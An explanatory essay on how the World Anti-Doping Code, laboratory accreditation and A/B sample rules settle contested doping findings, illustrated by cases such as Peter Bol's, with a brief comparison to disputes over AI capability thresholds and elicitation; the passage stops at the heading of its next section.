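# How anti-doping rules settle contested laboratory findings, and what they offer for disputes over AI capabilities

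## How a doping case runs, and the AI question it is compared with

Anti-doping rules forbid athletes to use certain drugs and methods, and they govern how sports bodies test for them and punish violations. Most international sport follows the World Anti-Doping Code, which the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in Montreal maintains. International federations, national anti-doping agencies and the organizers of major events, known collectively as anti-doping organizations, adopt the Code, test athletes and bring cases under it. WADA-accredited laboratories analyze the samples. If an athlete contests the outcome, a hearing panel rules first, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne, usually makes the final ruling.

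Some of these disputes are about a borderline laboratory result. A laboratory measures slightly more of a substance than the rules allow, or finds a trace so small that contaminated meat might explain it. The athlete argues that the measurement is wrong, or that it is right but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Very few people in the sport can check either claim, and the next race will take place whether or not the scientists agree, so someone has to rule.

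A similar dispute can arise over an AI model. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers duties or restrictions. For example, a developer might commit to hold back any model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A capability finding is an evaluator's conclusion that a model has or has not reached such a threshold. The finding depends partly on elicitation, the effort made in testing to draw out the most the model can do. A model that fails a task under light prompting may pass it with better tools and more attempts. When a finding is near the threshold, the developer can therefore object that the tests overstate the danger, and an outsider can object that they miss it. No treaty body yet rules on such disputes, and the company that built the model often wrote the threshold and made the finding.

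### One case, from the sample to the appeal

The stages below are those of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027. The 2021 edition applies until then. A copy of the 2027 Code marked up against the 2021 text shows that the stages come in the same order in both.

Suppose a distance runner competes internationally, and her international federation, the body that governs her sport worldwide, orders a test after a race. An official notifies her and watches while she provides a urine specimen. She divides it between two bottles, marked A and B, and seals both. The bottles travel to the laboratory under a code number instead of her name. The federation may hire a contractor to do all this, but it stays fully responsible for the contractor's work. Because it ordered the test, it is also normally in charge of whatever follows, which the Code calls results management.

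The federation chooses the laboratory, and the runner has no say. Only a laboratory that WADA has accredited or otherwise approved can supply the analysis that directly establishes the presence of a banned substance in a sample. The laboratory opens the A sample and keeps the B sample sealed in case anyone needs to check the first result. If it finds an anabolic steroid, for example, it sends the federation an adverse analytical finding, which is a report that the sample contains a prohibited substance or its traces. For most substances any reported quantity is enough, but for some the laboratory reports a finding only above a set figure. The laboratory reports only the chemistry, and others decide whether the runner has broken a rule.

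The federation does an initial review before it tells her anything. It looks for a therapeutic use exemption (permission to take a banned substance for a medical condition), any apparent departure from the standards for collecting and analyzing samples, and signs that the substance entered her body by a permitted route. It also searches ADAMS, WADA's database, and contacts WADA and the other relevant organizations to find out whether she has a previous violation.

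If the review finds nothing that explains the result, the federation notifies the runner and, at the same time, her national anti-doping agency, WADA and any other organization with a right to appeal. The federation may then publicly name her and the substance, but it does not have to. Until it does, the organizations it notified may share the information only with people who need to know. The runner can request analysis of the B sample or waive it, and the federation may order the analysis even if she does not want it.

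The notice also brings a provisional suspension, which keeps her out of competition while the case is pending. For a steroid, the federation must suspend her when it sends the notice, before any panel has heard her. It can choose whether to do so for "specified substances", which are drugs that athletes are more likely to have taken for some reason other than performance. The suspension applies in every sport whose governing bodies have accepted the Code, so she cannot compete in triathlons in the meantime. If the B sample does not confirm the A sample, the suspension for presence of the substance ends, and she may rejoin an event in progress if that is still possible without disrupting it.

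The case can end here if the runner accepts the sanction that the federation proposes, or if she misses the deadline for a challenge and so loses her right to a hearing. If she contests the charge, the federation must provide a hearing within a reasonable time before a fair and impartial panel. The panel must also be "operationally independent", which roughly means that the people who manage cases for the federation cannot sit on it or influence it. The federation prosecutes the case and must prove it to "comfortable satisfaction", a standard above a balance of probability and below proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the runner, the federation and WADA all consent, CAS can settle the case in a single hearing, which avoids the cost of two full hearings.

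If the panel finds against her, she automatically loses her result in that race, with any medal, points and prize money. The panel also sets a period of ineligibility, during which she may not compete. Its length depends on matters such as the kind of substance, whether she acted intentionally and whether she can establish how the drug got into her body. The panel must give its reasons in writing. Its decision then binds every organization that has accepted the Code, in every sport, without new proceedings. Once no further appeal is open, the federation has 20 days to publish the outcome. If she wins, the federation ordinarily needs her consent to publish anything about the case, unless her identity is already public.

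Since the runner competes internationally, her appeal goes straight to CAS. An athlete at national level would usually go first to an appeal body in her own country. The runner has 21 days to appeal from receiving the decision, or from receiving the complete case file if a party entitled to it has asked for it in time. The federation can also appeal if the panel cleared her, as can her national agency, WADA and, where the Olympic or Paralympic Games are affected, the committees that run them. WADA's period for appealing starts only after everyone else's has expired. The woman who finished second cannot appeal, since WADA notes in a comment on the appeal rules that they leave out athletes who might benefit from a rival's disqualification.

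CAS hears the case afresh. The parties can bring new evidence and arguments, and the first panel's view carries no weight, although its decision stays in force during the appeal unless CAS orders otherwise. After that, courts can carry out only the limited review that applies to arbitration awards.

WADA does rather little in a case like this one. It receives the notices and decisions, may ask for the file, and can appeal or join someone else's appeal. Its powers matter more when the responsible organization does too little. If the federation failed to decide the runner's case by a reasonable deadline set by WADA, WADA could go directly to CAS as though the federation had cleared her. In the rare case that an organization wants to drop an adverse finding after the initial review, the 2027 Code adds a requirement that it first ask an independent review expert for an opinion.

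### The Code and the documents beneath it

Instructions for sealing a bottle correctly, or for identifying a steroid in the laboratory, are in other documents, which WADA arranges in levels below the Code.

The Code is the top level, and it defines the violations and sets the rules of proof, the sanctions and the rights of appeal. An organization that adopts it must copy certain articles, including the list of violations and the burdens of proof, into its own rules without changing their substance, so that panels in different countries apply the same test. Organizations have more freedom in other areas. For instance, a federation can design its own procedure for managing results if it meets the minimum requirements. The comments printed under the articles are used to interpret them, and several of the rules that matter most in laboratory disputes appear in full only in those comments.

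The next level is the International Standards, which are mandatory. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, written before the final vote on the 2027 text, lists eight that went through the latest revision, not counting the Prohibited List, which WADA reviews every year. The standards for testing, laboratories and results management are the ones relevant to the runner's case. The 2021 system has a single standard for testing and investigations, which the 2027 system splits in two.

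Technical Documents belong to the same mandatory level and are more detailed. WADA gives the example of an extra analytical procedure that laboratories must carry out before reporting a certain finding as adverse. The 2027 text adds Technical Letters to this level, with binding requirements for analyzing, interpreting and reporting particular substances. Guidelines and templates form the lowest level. WADA recommends them, and an organization may adopt them word for word, alter them or write its own.

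The levels also differ in how quickly WADA can change them. An amendment to the Code needs two thirds of WADA's Foundation Board, including a majority of the voting members from the public sector and a majority of those from the Olympic movement. The smaller Executive Committee can revise an International Standard after reasonable consultation. It can also issue a Technical Document that takes effect on the day WADA publishes it, without consulting first if the matter is urgent. WADA defends this arrangement as a way to update technical detail without reopening the Code. But it also means that the threshold for a reportable result can change between editions of the Code, which matters most to athletes whose results are close to the threshold.

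The Code has changed slowly. WADA was founded in 1999, and Riedl (2025), in *A guide to the expected changes to the WADA Code*, traces its founding partly to the 1998 Festina scandal, when French customs officers stopped a cycling team's car full of doping products shortly before the Tour de France. A world conference in Copenhagen approved the first Code in 2003, and it took effect in 2004. It was revised in 2009, 2015 and 2021, with narrower amendments in 2018 and 2019. A conference in Katowice, Poland, approved the 2021 edition in November 2019 (insidethegames, *WADA issues reminder as 2021 World Anti-Doping Code enters into force*, 2021).

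WADA began work on the 2027 edition of the Code in September 2023 and held three rounds of consultation, which by its own count drew more than 5,000 comments from over 160 commenters. The Foundation Board approved the Code in Busan, South Korea, on 5 December 2025, and the Executive Committee approved the accompanying standards, according to *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards*, a page from Australia's national anti-doping agency, Sport Integrity Australia. The final text was published on 13 February 2026, according to Football Legal's *WADA Announces 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026). It differs slightly from the text the board approved. *WADA publishes final versions of 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a notice from the international federation World Bowls, describes the differences as corrected references, aligned clauses and grammatical fixes that do not change the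 meaning.

The 2027 Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. A panel that hears a case after that date about an earlier alleged violation must apply the substantive rules in force at the time of the violation, unless it decides that the athlete should benefit from a milder new rule (a principle called *lex mitior*). The procedural rules of the 2027 Code apply at once. Panels will therefore keep applying the 2021 rules on what counts as a violation for some time after the new Code replaces them.

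### Why the rules bind athletes, and where governments come in

The World Anti-Doping Code binds the runner even though she never signed it. The organizations that accept the Code and undertake to apply it are called Signatories. Sport Integrity Australia lists them as international federations, major event organizers, national Olympic and Paralympic committees, national anti-doping organizations and other bodies of significance in sport. Each Signatory must write the Code into its own rules and require its member organizations to comply. A national federation passes the obligation on to its clubs and license holders, and the runner accepts it as a condition of taking part. She has to accept the ban on steroids to enter the race, much as she has to accept the rule against leaving her lane.

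The Code's introduction describes anti-doping rules as sport rules, distinct from criminal and civil law, and says courts and tribunals should respect the difference. National standards for criminal or civil trials are not meant to limit these rules, but those who apply them must respect human rights and the principle of proportionality. Athletes have little power to negotiate the rules, because refusing them means giving up serious competition.

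WADA monitors whether signatories comply with the Code, and disputes over compliance can go to CAS. A federation that does not comply risks having its sport excluded from the Olympic Games for a period and losing funding from the Olympic movement. It may withdraw from the Code on six months' notice, but it then no longer counts as compliant.

Governments are not Signatories to the Code. They commit to anti-doping rules by treaty, chiefly through the International Convention against Doping in Sport, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in Paris on 19 October 2005. The convention recognizes the Code's role, but a state that ratifies it takes on obligations to other states rather than to WADA. The convention's Conference of Parties decides how to monitor governments' compliance, and WADA has only an advisory role. Europe also has an older treaty,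 the Council of Europe's anti-doping convention. In the Council of Europe's report on the Busan conference, *World anti-doping code 2027 and international standards adopted in Busan*, the organization's deputy secretary general, Bjørn Berge, described the two conventions as together forming the legally binding framework for states.

What a government then does depends largely on domestic law. Australia's government introduced a bill in September 2026 to implement the 2027 Code, and Parliament passed it the following month. Sport Integrity Australia also works with WADA on a national anti-doping policy for the country's sports to adopt. Some states go well beyond what the Code requires. According to insidethegames, Kenya's Anti-Doping Act of 2016 made doping an offence that can carry a prison sentence, a penalty no sports tribunal can impose. These measures give a government no say in whether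 the runner's sample was positive. A state takes part in an individual case only through its national anti-doping agency, and only if that agency is a public body, as Australia's is.

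## How laboratories are accredited, checked and suspended

The case against the runner starts with a measurement that she cannot repeat, made by a WADA-accredited laboratory. A hearing panel will presume that the laboratory worked properly unless she shows otherwise. Much therefore depends on how WADA decides which laboratories to accredit, and how it finds out when one is no longer reliable.

WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) contains the rules for accrediting, checking and suspending laboratories, and replaces the 2021 edition when the 2027 Code takes effect. There are roughly 30 accredited laboratories worldwide. Shanghai's joined on 2 December 2025 (China Daily, *Shanghai Anti-Doping Lab earns WADA accreditation*, 2025), which made China the fourth country with two, after the United States, Germany and Spain.

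### Getting accredited

A laboratory can apply for accreditation only if its country has ratified the UNESCO convention, has paid its annual contribution to WADA and runs a testing program that complies with the Code. The laboratory needs letters in which anti-doping organizations together promise it at least 3,000 samples a year, including 2,500 of urine. Its host institution, such as a university or hospital, must guarantee at least three years of funding. WADA's Executive Committee can still reject a laboratory that meets these conditions because the region does not need another one, or for any other reason.

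If the committee accepts the application, the laboratory becomes a candidate and finds an accredited laboratory to mentor it. WADA inspects the candidate and sends it at least ten test samples without revealing what is in them. The laboratory then enters a probationary phase, with at least 15 more such samples over about a year, followed by a final test with another 15 or more. It must report the results of that test within seven days of opening the samples. For its first year after accreditation, it needs a second opinion from another laboratory before it reports an adverse finding.

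During probation the laboratory must also obtain accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Outside bodies grant this accreditation, not WADA. One of them, the American association A2LA, checks a laboratory's technical competence, its quality management and whether it can trace its results. Once the accreditation covers a method, the laboratory does not have to show athletes or anyone else outside how it validated the method or how it scored in WADA's tests. If it exceptionally uses a method that its accreditation does not cover, it may have to produce both.

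A laboratory must be independent of the organizations that send it samples. No anti-doping organization, sports body or sports ministry may run it, and it must control its own budget, staff, equipment and reporting. It may still accept grants from those bodies, and it depends on their business. WADA may suspend a laboratory that analyzes fewer than 3,000 samples in a year, on the reasoning that laboratories need regular work to stay proficient. Even a laboratory free of outside control therefore has a reason to keep its largest customers happy.

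According to WADA's implementation guide, the 2021 edition required the host country's own program to collect 3,000 samples a year, which could have kept laboratories out of small countries in poorly served regions. The 2027 edition allows organizations from several countries to reach that number together. It also limits probation to three years except in exceptional circumstances, introduces an annual re-accreditation fee, and makes research a condition of staying accredited.

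### Test samples and the price of an error

After accreditation, WADA keeps testing laboratories through its External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS), in which it sends them three kinds of sample and compares what they report. With an open sample, WADA tells the laboratory what to look for, usually to teach a method or gather data. With a blind sample, the laboratory knows WADA is testing it but does not know what the sample contains. A double-blind sample looks like an ordinary urine or blood sample from an athlete, so the laboratory does not know it is a test.

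A laboratory knows that a blind sample is a test, so its best analyst can run the sample twice and check every figure before reporting. Double-blind samples look like ordinary ones and therefore measure the laboratory's routine work. They are harder to arrange because WADA needs anti-doping organizations to slip them into their own deliveries with the usual paperwork. An article on the site of AIMS, an alliance of sports federations, quotes a description of the double-blind program as the "gold standard" for measuring a laboratory's quality. The 2027 edition allows WADA to send double-blind samples on its own initiative during a major event such as the Olympics. Previously, the organizer or whoever else was responsible for testing requested them.

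WADA can also check work on real samples. It may inspect a laboratory at any time, in exceptional cases without notice, and have stored samples analyzed again, there or elsewhere. WADA staff lead the inspection teams, which may include scientists from other accredited laboratories.

WADA has moved the yearly number of test samples and the scale of points for errors out of the 2027 standard and into separate Technical Documents, which it can revise more easily. Some limits stay in the standard. The table shows the number of false results in 12 months at which the Laboratory Expert Advisory Group, the specialists who advise WADA on laboratories, must recommend a restriction or suspension, whatever the laboratory's points total.

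| Type of error | In WADA's test samples alone | In test samples and routine work combined |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 2 | 3 |
| False negative | 3 | 4 |
| Any mixture of the two | No separate limit | 4 |

The limits are tighter for false positives, which can end an innocent athlete's career, than for false negatives, which let a doped athlete compete. Errors count separately only if their causes are unrelated. If one faulty procedure made a laboratory miss the same steroid in five samples, that would count as one error in this table.

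A stricter rule applies to false positives that have consequences for an athlete. After even one, the laboratory must immediately stop the affected analyses and tell its customers. If it does not correct the fault in time, the expert group must recommend a restriction or suspension. If it reports such false positives repeatedly, it loses its accreditation, even if they all had the same cause.

### From correction to revocation

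When an inspection finds a shortcoming, the laboratory normally has 30 days to report how it corrected the problem. The next step up is an analytical testing restriction, a partial suspension that stops the laboratory from using one method or testing for one class of substance. WADA uses this restriction only for analyses outside the standard set that laboratories run on every sample. If the fault is in the standard set, WADA ordinarily suspends the whole laboratory.

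A restriction or suspension initially lasts six months, and WADA can extend it by up to six more. If a suspended laboratory has not corrected the problem by then, the expert group must recommend revocation. A laboratory that loses its accreditation has to apply again from the beginning, although it can ask for a faster process.

The chair of WADA's Executive Committee decides on restrictions and suspensions, and the full committee decides on revocations. A laboratory that disagrees with the expert group can usually put its case to a disciplinary committee that WADA sets up. It cannot do so if it has reached the maximum number of points, or if it has not fixed the cause of a false positive that harmed an athlete. In those cases it can still appeal to CAS within 21 days, but the suspension applies as soon as WADA notifies it.

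If WADA suspended the laboratory holding the runner's sample, the laboratory would have to stop work and could not throw anything away without WADA's written approval. Within 30 days it would have to arrange, at its own expense, to send another laboratory every sample that it had not opened, was still analyzing or had found suspicious but not yet reported. The federation that ordered the runner's test would choose the new laboratory. If the suspended laboratory had already reported her A sample as positive and she then asked for her B sample to be analyzed, both would go to the new laboratory, which would reanalyze the A sample before analyzing the B.

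The reason for a suspension also determines which samples the laboratory must send to another laboratory. After a false positive, it must send earlier positives found with the same procedure for the same class of substance. After a false negative, it must send samples with negative results that it had not yet reported. If its own investigation casts doubt on results it has already reported, it must also send those samples, provided they are still in storage. An athlete whose sample tested negative can therefore later receive a positive finding from the other laboratory.

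### Suspensions in practice

WADA revoked the accreditation of Rio de Janeiro's laboratory in 2013, the year before Brazil hosted football's World Cup. It later reaccredited the laboratory, then suspended it from 22 June 2016, about six weeks before the Olympic Games opened there. According to theScore's *WADA suspends accreditation of Rio doping laboratory*, WADA said the laboratory did not conform to international standards but did not disclose the details. The laboratory's directors said in a statement reported by Horse & Hound that they expected normal operations to resume in July. WADA lifted the suspension that month, in time for the Games.

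The cause is much clearer for the Paris laboratory, the only one in France, which handled about 13,500 samples in 2016. In the spring of 2017 France's anti-doping agency ran a large testing operation among bodybuilders, and some of their samples contained so much steroid that they contaminated others in the laboratory (francetvinfo, *Le laboratoire antidopage français de Châtenay-Malabry suspendu*, 2017). The agency reported the problem to WADA on 28 August, and WADA provisionally suspended the laboratory on 24 September. In November WADA set the suspension at up to six months, with an audit to follow (20 Minutes, *Le laboratoire de Chatenay-Malabry suspendu jusqu'à six mois*, 2017).

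The Paris laboratory itself reported the problem that WADA acted on, which is somewhat reassuring. But an athlete would have struggled to expose any false positives caused by this sort of contamination. The laboratory also belonged to the national anti-doping agency, and the 2027 standard prohibits such ownership.

WADA sometimes suspends laboratories for reasons other than their own mistakes. It suspended the Madrid laboratory in June 2016 because it had decided in March that Spain's anti-doping agency did not comply with the Code (AP's *World Anti-Doping Agency suspends Madrid lab's accreditation* (2016)). The 2027 standard gives WADA more discretion in a related situation, where a laboratory's sample numbers fall because WADA has declared one of its customers non-compliant. WADA can then let the laboratory keep its accreditation and require extra checks.

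Suspensions disrupt testing more in regions with no other laboratory nearby. Athletics Africa's *WADA suspends accreditation of Africa's only doping lab in Bloemfontein* covered a suspension that lasted until 30 September 2016. During that time, South Africa had to send its samples to an accredited laboratory on another continent. WADA suspended the South African laboratory again in 2024, according to Daily Maverick's *The complex world of anti-doping politics makes it harder to catch cheats* (2026).

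### Who checks WADA

WADA writes the standard, sends out the test samples, marks the results and decides the penalties. Accreditation bodies provide some outside scrutiny. They decide independently of WADA whether a laboratory keeps its ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, and if they withdraw it, the expert group must recommend at least a restriction. But they use WADA's standard when they assess an anti-doping laboratory, and their job is to assess the laboratory, not whether WADA's test samples are difficult enough or its points scale strict enough.

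CAS can overrule WADA's decision about a laboratory only if the laboratory appeals. Athletes who doubt the laboratory's work cannot appeal, and a laboratory has no reason to appeal a decision that was too lenient. The wider dispute over WADA's accountability has not produced another way to challenge these decisions. Travis Tygart, who runs the US Anti-Doping Agency, wants outside experts to audit WADA, which told Daily Maverick that it already undergoes routine audits. Their disagreement is mainly about how WADA handled Russia and a group of Chinese swimmers, and an audit of those cases would not necessarily test the laboratory scheme.

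To its credit, WADA has suspended laboratories even when this was awkward, as it did in Rio. It suspended the Beijing laboratory in July 2021, about seven months before the city hosted the Winter Olympics. WADA would probably have waited if it had only wanted its laboratories to look good. Infobae's *WADA suspends the accreditation of the Beijing Laboratory* (2021) reports that the laboratory had to take five remedial steps.

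WADA's willingness to act against laboratories does not show how often they are wrong, and a handful of test samples cannot measure rare errors well. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory wrongly reported one in every 1,000 clean samples as positive. It would produce about three false positives among 3,000 clean samples a year. If WADA sent it 15 clean test samples, the chance of catching even one false positive would be about 1.5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, WADA would need about 3,000 clean test samples with no errors. Test samples are much better at finding a laboratory that regularly misses a substance or cannot measure it properly.

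For substances where the amount matters, proficiency testing also measures how closely laboratories agree. It usually does this with a z-score, which is the laboratory's result minus the reference value, divided by the spread that the organizers consider acceptable. If the reference is 100 units and the acceptable spread is 5, a result of 112 gives a z-score of 2.4. By convention, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning and a score above 3 is a failure. Meija, Possolo and colleagues (2024), in *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA*, proposed replacing the generic methods that WADA had used with a framework built for its own scheme. Agreement between laboratories is useful evidence, but if the reference value is an average of the participants' results, it will not reveal an error that they all share.

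WADA already holds much of the evidence needed to settle how reliable the laboratories are. If it combined all the laboratories' test results over several years, it could estimate the false positive rate far better than any one laboratory's record allows, and publish the estimate without naming any laboratory. WADA announces suspensions on its website, but its standard protects laboratories from outsiders' demands for their EQAS data, on the ground that WADA and the accreditation bodies already review the data. The runner cannot see the scores, so she has to accept that review as sufficient.

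## A samples, B samples and what counts as a positive result

Under WADA's 2021 laboratory standard, the laboratory analyzes the runner's A sample in two rounds, screening and confirmation, and reports a positive only after the second.

### Screening and confirmation

In the first round, the laboratory screens a small measured portion of urine, called an aliquot, for many drugs at once. It runs control samples in the same batch, some clean and some containing a known drug. Screening only identifies samples that need further testing, and the laboratory sets its own criteria for choosing them. A mistake at this stage does not invalidate a positive result that the second round properly establishes.

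To confirm a screening result, the laboratory checks that the code on the A bottle matches its internal code, then takes a fresh aliquot from the bottle. The confirmation test must distinguish the drug from similar compounds at least as well as the screening test. Where possible, the laboratory should also prepare the urine differently or use a different technique. It may repeat the test on another aliquot if a control fails or the result is unclear, and the repeat cancels the earlier result.

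For most drugs, including the runner's steroid, laboratories confirm a drug's presence with chromatography and mass spectrometry. The urine extract travels through a long, narrow column, and different compounds come out after different times, called their retention times. The mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments, or ions, and measures the amount of each. The analyst compares both results with those of a pure reference sample of the drug. If the reference comes out after 12.4 minutes and its three main ions have intensities in the ratio 100 to 60 to 25, a matching compound in the runner's urine has to come out at nearly the same time, with the same ions in nearly the same ratio. A WADA Technical Document sets the tolerances, so two analysts with the same data should usually reach the same answer.

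Erythropoietin, or EPO, is harder to identify. The kidneys make this hormone, which raises the number of red blood cells, and endurance athletes have injected a synthetic version for the same effect. The two are almost the same protein, but they carry different sugar chains, so they move differently through a gel when an electric current is applied. The laboratory puts each sample in its own lane of the gel, makes the EPO visible with antibodies, and looks at where the dark bands appear and how they spread.

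Laboratories follow numerical rules for some of the reading. *Erythropoietin (EPO)*, a page from German Sport University Cologne, which houses an accredited laboratory, gives one for a gel that separates proteins by electric charge. The sample is positive if at least two bands in the synthetic region are more intense than the strongest band in the natural region. The page cites WADA's Technical Document of 2014, so later rules may differ. Someone still has to decide whether a faint smear counts as a band. If interfering material or faint bands make the result inconclusive, the laboratory has to report it as atypical, as the Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* explains.

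### Why any amount usually counts

Under both the 2021 and 2027 editions of WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code*, any reported quantity of a prohibited substance is a violation, unless the substance has a decision limit, a set figure that the result must exceed. WADA also sets minimum reporting levels for some substances, and laboratories should not normally report findings below them.

The rule makes most sense for synthetic drugs, which the body does not produce. The concentration in urine depends on both the dose and when the athlete took it, so a trace could remain from a large dose taken weeks earlier or come from a contaminated supplement taken yesterday. No single cutoff would separate these two cases. Under the Code, the athlete's explanation can instead affect the penalty.

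More sensitive laboratories catch more athletes. WADA sets a minimum concentration that every laboratory must be able to detect, and the screening method has to detect half of that or less. If the minimum were 2 nanograms per milliliter, every laboratory would have to detect 1 nanogram per milliliter. A better-equipped laboratory might detect a tenth of that, and its positives would be equally valid. A laboratory may also report a drug below its own estimated limit of detection if the confirmation test clearly identifies it.

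### The B sample

If the runner requests the B analysis, or the federation wants it anyway, the federation should tell the laboratory within 15 days of the A report. The same laboratory does the B analysis, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it and WADA approves another laboratory in writing.

The runner may watch the laboratory open the B bottle, take the urine it needs and reseal the bottle, and she can bring up to two representatives. She or one representative may also observe the other steps if this does not disrupt the laboratory. If nobody attends for her, the laboratory appoints an independent witness. Before anyone opens the bottle, she or the witness checks the seal and the code numbers and signs a form confirming that they are in order. If she refuses to sign because the seal looks damaged or the numbers do not match, the laboratory must stop and ask for instructions. If she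 refuses for any other reason, it records the reason and continues.

For most drugs, the B analysis has to identify the same substance but not the same amount, and the laboratory may look for a different breakdown product. For substances that the body also makes and that have a threshold, the B result must be above the threshold but does not have to be close to the A result.

If the B sample is negative, the whole test counts as negative. The laboratory must tell the federation and WADA at once and investigate why the samples disagree, and it should report its findings within seven days. As with the A sample, the laboratory may repeat an inconclusive B analysis and discard the first result. This is reasonable when a control has failed, but the laboratory decides partly by its own judgment whether an analysis is inconclusive, and the B result could contradict its earlier report.

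### The routes to proof

Article 2.1.2 of the Code gives three ways to prove that a prohibited substance was present. The A result is enough if the athlete waives the B analysis and nobody analyzes the B sample. If the B sample is analyzed, it must confirm the A result. If only one bottle is usable, the laboratory splits its contents in two and analyzes one part, and the other part must confirm the result unless the athlete waives that analysis.

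A laboratory can split the B sample in two, which is useful when it retests stored urine years later and has little or nothing left in the A bottle. The athlete should be invited to watch the split, and an independent witness must be there whether or not she attends. She has no right to attend the analysis of the first part. Splitting gives her a second analysis, but both parts come from the same bottle, so testing the second part cannot reveal anything that went wrong in that bottle before the split.

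An anti-doping organization that cannot prove presence may still be able to prove use, a separate violation under Article 2.2, with any reliable evidence, such as a confession or a witness. WADA's comment on the article also allows it to rely on the A or B sample alone if the data are reliable and it satisfactorily explains why the other sample did not provide confirmation. A broken B bottle might be a good explanation, but it is harder to think of one if the laboratory properly analyzed the B sample and found nothing. The comment does not rule out such a case, so a negative B sample may not end the matter. The Code sets the bans for presence and use in the same article, so a use charge is not a lesser one.

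An organization can also bring both charges at once. In September 2026 the anti-doping division of CAS ruled that Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov had committed a violation through both presence and use of a steroid. The evidence came from re-analysis of a sample he gave in August 2016, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*.

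Article 6.5 limits further analysis of a urine sample. The laboratory may repeat or add analyses freely until the organization notifies the runner that the sample is the basis for a charge of presence. After that, the organization needs her consent or a hearing panel's approval. Without this limit, an organization with a weak case could keep testing until it got a better result. Under the 2027 Code, the limit ends when the case is finally resolved.

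### The Peter Bol case

Peter Bol, an Australian runner who finished fourth in the 800 meters at the Tokyo Olympics, gave a urine sample out of competition in October 2022. The laboratory reported the A sample as positive for synthetic EPO, and on 10 January 2023 he received a mandatory provisional suspension. According to Sport Integrity Australia's *Statement on the Peter Bol matter*, a laboratory must get a second opinion from an expert in WADA's EPO working group before it reports an EPO result as positive or atypical.

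Bol's B sample came back atypical, and his suspension ended a month after it began. An atypical result does not count as negative, so the case stayed open. Bol could compete again but did not know whether he would be charged.

Bol's lawyers argued that the laboratory had misread both samples. In *Expert Opinion of Dr. David D. Y. Chen*, a report for the defense, Chen (2023), a chemistry professor at the University of British Columbia, compared the laboratory's files with WADA's Technical Document on EPO and concluded that both samples were negative. The law firm Global Sports Advocates (2023) cited his conclusion in a letter to Sport Integrity Australia and complained that the laboratory never ran a second kind of gel test that Bol had requested on the B sample.

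The Code required Sport Integrity Australia to investigate, and the agency had a different accredited laboratory and a different EPO expert analyze the samples further. The experts disagreed about whether the result was positive or negative, and the A sample was now reported as negative. The agency closed the case in August 2023. ESPN reported that the agency had found the positive test to be wrong, but its own *Update on Peter Bol matter* refers only to "varying expert opinions".

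Specialists working under the same rules had called Bol's urine positive, atypical and negative. The B sample helped him by ending his suspension and leading to the investigation. If the first laboratory had also read the B sample as positive, the agency would have had sufficient proof of a violation under Article 2.1.2, and a second laboratory might never have been involved.

WADA said it had no reason to question the EPO method but would assess the process for reviewing results. The national federation, Athletics Australia, asked for the terms of the review and a commitment to publish its findings. Later in 2023, the LawInSport article *Peter Bol* criticised WADA for not explaining the inconsistent results or giving any update on the timing or scope of the review.

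### Are the criteria too subjective?

A year before the Bol case closed, the Norwegian scientists Nissen-Meyer, Skotland and Boye argued in *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* (2022) that cases like it were likely. They said that most doping tests lack a fixed limit that settles whether a result is positive, so the outcome can depend on which laboratory receives the sample and who reads it. They also argued that without such limits nobody can work out how often a test is wrong.

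One of the paper's examples is Steven Colvert, an Irish sprinter. The Cologne laboratory saw a slight spread above his natural EPO band and read it as synthetic EPO. According to the paper, the lanes of athletes who had not taken the drug looked much the same. When his defense objected, representatives of two accredited laboratories replied that only an expert could clearly identify such low doses. The arbitrators found him guilty.

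Another is Benedikt Karus, a German amateur runner who received a four-year ban. The paper attributes much, and perhaps all, of the synthetic EPO in his lane to leakage from neighboring lanes that contained control samples. A Tokyo laboratory tested the same sample with mass spectrometry and found no synthetic EPO. That result supports Karus's case but does not settle it, because mass spectrometry may not detect amounts as small as the original test can.

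Evi Sachenbacher-Stehle, a German biathlete, tested positive for a trace of a stimulant at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the laboratory there, later wrote that he would normally have ignored such a small amount. He reported it partly because the laboratory needed some positives while it was hiding those of Russian athletes.

Setting a clear decision limit for every drug, as the paper proposes, would have removed Rodchenkov's choice over what to report in the Sochi case. It would do less in Colvert's case, because the dispute was over whether a smear on the gel showed any synthetic EPO, and a limit on the amount does not settle that. For most drugs, the criteria for retention times and ion ratios already provide a numerical test of identity, and laboratories can estimate its error rate by running it on samples known to be clean. The charge of subjectivity is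 therefore much stronger for EPO than for the runner's steroid.

WADA has responded by defending the method and relying on a second expert. A new WADA Technical Document for 2026 extends this approach to another test by requiring a second opinion before a laboratory reports that an athlete has had a transfusion of someone else's blood. A second opinion should catch careless readings, but both experts look at the same images and apply the same criteria. An expert who knows that the laboratory suspects doping may also find it harder to see an ambiguous band as innocent.

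### What a second bottle can catch

The B sample is best at catching accidents that affect only one analysis. If the laboratory switched two tubes, or if another athlete's urine contaminated the runner's aliquot, the B sample should be clean. It can also reveal a misreading, as it partly did for Bol, though the same laboratory reads both samples.

The B sample protects a clean athlete much less when the same cause affects both bottles. Suppose one clean A sample in 1,000 wrongly tests positive. If all errors were independent, a clean athlete would fail both tests about once in a million. If half the errors came from a cause that both samples share, she would fail both about once in 2,000, so the B sample would only halve the risk.

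A flaw in the test method can affect both samples in the same way. Some people carry a variant of the EPO gene, c.577del, that can make their natural EPO look like the synthetic kind on a gel. A carrier's B sample would show the same band as the A sample, however carefully the laboratory worked. A DNA test on the athlete's blood can check for the variant, according to *Peter Bol and the case of the atypical test* from New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission.

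## Decision limits: allowing for measurement error at a threshold

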